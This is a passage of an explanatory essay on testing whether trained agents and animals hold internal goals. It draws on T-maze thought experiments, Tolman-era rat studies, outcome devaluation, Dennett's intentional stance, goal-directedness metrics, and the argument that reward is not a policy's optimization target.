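Passing all four tests doesn't prove that an agent stores a target either, because a large enough table of responses could produce every entry in the value agent's column without containing one. But with two possible signs and k independent yes-or-no changes to the maze, the table needs 2 × 2^k entries, which is 32 for these four changes and 2,048 for ten. An agent that stores a target and works out what to do needs no new entry for a new combination. If an agent also passes tests on combinations that never occurred in training, a table is a poor explanation, though still a possible one.

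The place agent has an internal goal by the definition used so far, because it has a stored state that specifies an outcome and it steers towards that outcome when circumstances change. Only the value agent meets the stricter standard used by animal psychologists who follow Anthony Dickinson. They call an action goal-directed only if it depends both on what the animal has learned about the action's result and on how much it values that result now.

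Some of this disagreement is about what the goal is. The place agent ignores the news about the food, so it isn't pursuing food according to its value, but it may still be pursuing the west arm. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) defines a goal as a ranking of the experiences an agent might have, or strictly of the probabilities of different experiences. A rat ranks routes by how likely they are to lead to food when it is hungry, and to water when it is thirsty. A goal also determines which differences don't matter. Someone who only wants to get to the park can treat all routes there as equivalent, but someone who also wants coffee on the way must distinguish the routes that pass the café.

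Under this definition, the question of what is inside the four agents becomes a question of what they treat as equivalent. The place agent treats all runs that end in the west arm alike, whether the food there is good or bad, while the value agent distinguishes those runs by the quality of the food. The turn agent treats two left turns alike even when they lead to opposite arms, so any ranking that fits its behaviour would have to rank movements.

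### What the rats had learned

Tolman's group at Berkeley spent decades on this kind of test. In one experiment, described in *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior*, his student D. A. Macfarlane trained rats to swim through a maze for food, then put in a raised floor so that they had to wade. After a single run to adjust, they did as well as before. Wading and swimming use very different limb movements, so the rats can't have learned only a chain of muscle movements.

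The chapter concludes that the rats had learned where the goal box was and how to get there. The result doesn't show that much, because a rat that had learned a list of turns, such as left, right, left, could follow it equally well swimming or wading, as the turn agent could.

Place-versus-response experiments close this gap by changing where the animal starts. In 1946 Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish used a cross-shaped maze and started rats from opposite ends on different trials. One group always found food in the same place, so it had to turn left from one end and right from the other. Another group always found food by making the same turn, which led to a different place from each end. All eight rats in the place group learned quickly, but five of the eight in the turn group still hadn't learned after 72 trials. Results from later experiments were less one-sided, and rats tended to learn places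 when the room had clear landmarks and turns when it didn't.

In 1996 Packard and McGaugh started rats from the opposite end only in tests. In training, the rats always started from the same end and the food was always in the same arm, so they could find it by learning either the place or the turn. When tested after a week, most rats went to the familiar place. After a second week, most made the familiar turn, which took them to the wrong arm. They still knew the place, however, and went there again when Packard and McGaugh used a local anaesthetic to silence the caudate nucleus, a brain region involved in habits.

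So one animal can contain both the place agent and the turn agent, and practice can shift control from one to the other without changing the animal's score. The same might happen in a trained network. An agent could pass the opposite-start test early in training and fail it later. If a probe still found the place in the agent's memory state at that point, it would be detecting information that no longer controls the turn.

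The last row of the table comes from outcome-devaluation experiments. In a study Adams and Dickinson published in 1981, rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and received another kind free. The researchers then paired one of the foods with an injection that made the rats ill, until the rats refused to eat that food. In the test that followed, pressing the lever produced nothing, so the rats couldn't learn during the test that it led to bad food. They still pressed less if the food they now refused was the one they had earned by pressing than if it was the free one. They must have combined what they knew about the lever with the food's new value.

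Adams found in 1982 that practice also mattered. Rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses pressed less once the food lost its value, but rats that had made 500 kept pressing for food they would no longer eat. To an observer, the rats with more training would have looked more persistent and determined.

None of these experiments tested memory of a cue within a single episode. The food stayed in one place, or the lever kept its function, over days of training, so what the rats had learned corresponds more closely to an agent's weights than to its memory state. The same method can test a memory state if the experimenter chooses the sign at random on each run and makes the changes only after the sign has gone.

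### Memory without a goal, and goals without memory

An agent can remember a cue through any delay without the cue setting a goal for it, as the turn agent does. The turn agent's stored bit is linked to a response regardless of where that response leads. Even an untrained recurrent network, a simpler case, retains traces of its past inputs.

An agent can also pursue a target without memory. A thermostat brings the room back to its target temperature from above or below, and stops when it gets there, without a record of anything that happened earlier. Its target is part of its setting, just as a tendency to head for the top-right corner was part of the weights of the maze-solving network, which had no memory state. In other cases the target stays in view, as with a vehicle that always steers towards the brightest light. It will return to its course however often someone pushes it aside, because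 it reads the target again from each observation.

McDougall's guinea pig might be such a vehicle, because if it can see or smell the hole from the grass, it could return after every push without remembering anything. Behavior can therefore show two of McDougall's marks, striving and varied means, without memory. It can also show another, continuing after the stimulus has ended, even if the animal has no goal.

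Persistent approach to something in view can also be less flexible than it looks. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger built an alley in which a food cup moved away at twice a chick's speed when the chick approached, and came closer when the chick retreated. To eat, a chick had to walk away from the cup, but the chicks kept chasing it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, cite Heyes and Dickinson for the view that merely approaching food does not establish an intention to get it. The chicks' behavior supports this view, because they kept approaching the food even when approaching, which normally gets them food, kept it out of reach.

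Persistence can help researchers locate an internal goal when the target changes from episode to episode and the agent can no longer observe which target is current. Unless the surroundings record the target, an agent with a goal specific to the episode must keep at least enough information in its memory state to identify that goal. If the agent still succeeds after a delay, researchers can look for such a goal in its memory state, though it may not have one.

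### Goals that predict behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett would begin with a system's behaviour rather than its internals. On his account, a system has a goal if and only if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as having that goal. He calls this way of predicting the intentional stance. In the training maze, "it wants to get to the west arm" and "it makes the turn that the sign showed" both predict the behaviour of all four agents perfectly.

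The intentional stance also applies outside the training maze, so this isn't enough reason to say that all four agents have the same goal. If the agents start from the opposite side, the prediction based on the arm fails for two of them. The intentional stance therefore matches the table when the tests are varied enough. Dennett also argued that the patterns that make such predictions work are real, even though noticing them requires a particular stance.

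*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies this idea. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe it, the better one can predict a decision by assuming that it optimises some measure of success, the more goal-directed the decision is towards that measure. Random choices score lowest, and uniquely optimal choices score highest.

With one choice between two arms, the calculation is short. Suppose the agent chooses the signed arm with probability p, where p is at least ½. The best prediction of this kind also gives that arm a probability of p. Its advantage over a coin toss, measured in bits, is

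score = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An agent that guesses scores 0, one that is right 90% of the time scores 0.53, and one that is always right scores 1. In the training maze, then, all four agents score 1. Now let half of the runs start from the opposite side, and compare two candidate goals:

| Agent | Score for reaching the signed arm | Score for making the signed turn |
|---|---|---|
| Turn agent | 0 | 1 |
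| Place agent | 1 | 0 |

The score distinguishes the agents once the circumstances vary, but it doesn't distinguish a goal from a fixed response. The formula can treat any outcome as success, including "make a left turn", so the turn agent gets a full score for pursuing it. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand which outcomes are candidate goals.

Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a mouse in a grid with no cheese, where every path is equally good and random wandering is therefore indistinguishable from optimal search. The same is true if the mouse will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system can never be goal-directed towards something it can't affect, so these cases score 0. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is then also the highest score available, so every behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. But on a scale where guessing scores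 0, a score of 0 for every behaviour means that the test provides no evidence about the goal. That seems the right result for a grid without cheese, and the remedy is to test the mouse in a different environment.

Another problem is that an agent may have a goal but lack the ability to reach it. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a 2025 method by Everitt and colleagues that measures an agent's abilities separately, calculates the best it could do with them, and measures how close it comes to that. The check on the detour, with the sign still in view, is a small version of this method.

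### Looking for goals in the mechanism

The place agent and the large table of responses may behave alike in every test, so telling them apart may require looking inside. Xu and Rivera (2024), whose work Rajcic and Søgaard discuss, trained classifiers to tell from a network's activations whether it had learned from sparse or dense feedback, and took sparse feedback as a sign of goal-directedness. The T-maze is a counterexample because its main reward comes only at the end, yet an agent can earn all of it with one bit of memory and a fixed response.

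Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any such search can succeed in general, because different mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its raw weights. The classifiers did no better than chance.

This is weak evidence about goals because the networks sorted points and chose no actions. The failure may also come from using raw weights as the input. In a linear network with several layers, many sets of weights compute exactly the same thing, but multiplying the layers together gives the one line that the network uses to divide the points. Unless the two tasks happened to share a best line, either that product or the network's output on a few points should easily reveal the task. The result shows that it is hard to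 tell what a network does from its raw weights. Researchers who studied the Sokoban agents had more success with activations and edits, and found similar planning channels in networks trained from different starting weights.

A subtler objection is that part of a goal may lie outside the agent. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that searches for cheese but is only aware of searching for something yellow, so nothing inside it specifies cheese. We can still say what the mechanism does specify, because a yellow sponge would attract the mouse and a white cheese would not. The mouse is steered by yellow, which usually leads it to cheese in its surroundings. "Searching for something yellow" is therefore the useful description for predicting what the mouse will do in new surroundings.

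An agent may also represent its goal in a form that a probe isn't designed to detect. Rajcic and Søgaard cite El-Gaby and colleagues (2024), who recorded from mice working through a series of locations and found neurons that tracked how far the animal had progressed towards its next goal. They take this to mean that an animal can reach a goal without representing it explicitly. A probe for the goal's location might then find nothing in an agent that steers by its progress, so a negative result would not rule out an internal goal. Researchers could still test for one by intervening, for example by changing the agent's internal record of its progress and checking whether it stops early.

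### Reward and the aim of a trained policy

One might hope to skip all these tests. The designer knows what the agent got its reward for, so surely that is its goal? Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that this inference is a mistake, and the update rule shows why. In a simple policy gradient method, the change to the weights θ after an action a is

Δθ = α (G − b) ∇_θ log π(a | m)

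where α is the step size and b the return the algorithm expected. The actual return, G, only determines how large a step to take along the gradient, and whether to take it forwards or backwards. Nothing in the rule writes the idea of reward into the network. Doubling every reward and halving the step size would produce exactly the same weights.

Training therefore strengthens whatever computation led to rewarded actions. In the plain T-maze, all four agents earn the full 4 points on every run, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them. Which one training produces depends on the network's design, its starting weights and what it happens to learn first. Amir and colleagues similarly warn that an animal's preferences may not match the reward the experimenter has chosen. They also cite theoretical work showing that a reward signal cannot express every goal, which is another reason to distinguish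 an agent's goals from its reward.

However, reward can distinguish the agents if the training tasks make them behave differently. Suppose a fraction ε of the runs start from the opposite side. On those runs the turn agent gets −0.1 and the place agent gets 4, so the turn agent earns 4.1ε less per run on average. At ε = 1% the difference is 0.04 points, which random variation in training could easily hide. At 50% it is 2.05 points, more than half the available reward. Varying the starting side therefore favours agents that contain something like a target, and also varying the food's worth would favour the value agent.

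The argument also leaves open the possibility that a trained agent aims at reward. Some agents use a learned model to predict reward and search for the actions with the highest prediction, so predicted reward plainly functions as an aim for them. An ordinary policy might also come to pursue whatever earns a high score, if its training tasks were so varied that no simpler aim did as well. The update rule doesn't settle whether either kind of agent aims at reward, so answering that question requires experiments that separate reward from the things that usually accompany it.

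### Whether goals can be measured objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude more generally that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They argue that a measurement shows only how well a chosen model fits a system. Much of their argument concerns how finely to specify a goal. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. One could also ask whether it would accept cream cheese, or cheese that it could eat only tomorrow. Each added detail gives a different goal, and no set of tests rules out every alternative.

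The tests so far also don't show whether the place agent is heading for the west arm, for the poster on the wall behind it, or for the west in general. These possibilities predict different behaviour if the experimenter moves the poster or slides the whole maze across the room. What the agent then does depends on the agent, not on which description the experimenter preferred beforehand. Some questions about a goal's details may have no answer, but the goal could still steer behaviour without specifying, for example, the brand of cheese. McDougall remarks that a person who reaches for a glass of water to soothe an irritated throat may have only a very vague idea of the end they are pursuing.

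Rajcic and Søgaard's argument about dependence on a model is stronger. The turn agent scored 0 or 1 depending on which outcome was proposed as its goal, and the score would change again with the mixture of starts. A number for how goal-directed an agent is means very little without the candidate goal and the range of tests. The problem grows when agents respond to each other. If two mice compete for the cheese, one that moves away from it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, and the calculation has to include what each mouse expects the other to do. Exact methods for such cases quickly become impractical.

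They accept that such measures can be useful when their assumptions are stated openly, and they propose watching agents in realistic simulations to see how behaviour persists and adapts as conditions change, without first assuming an inner goal. In practice this comes close to running the four agents through the maze. They also admit a weakness that simulations share with the maze. People will keep finding new uses for these systems, and a test can only include circumstances that somebody thought of.
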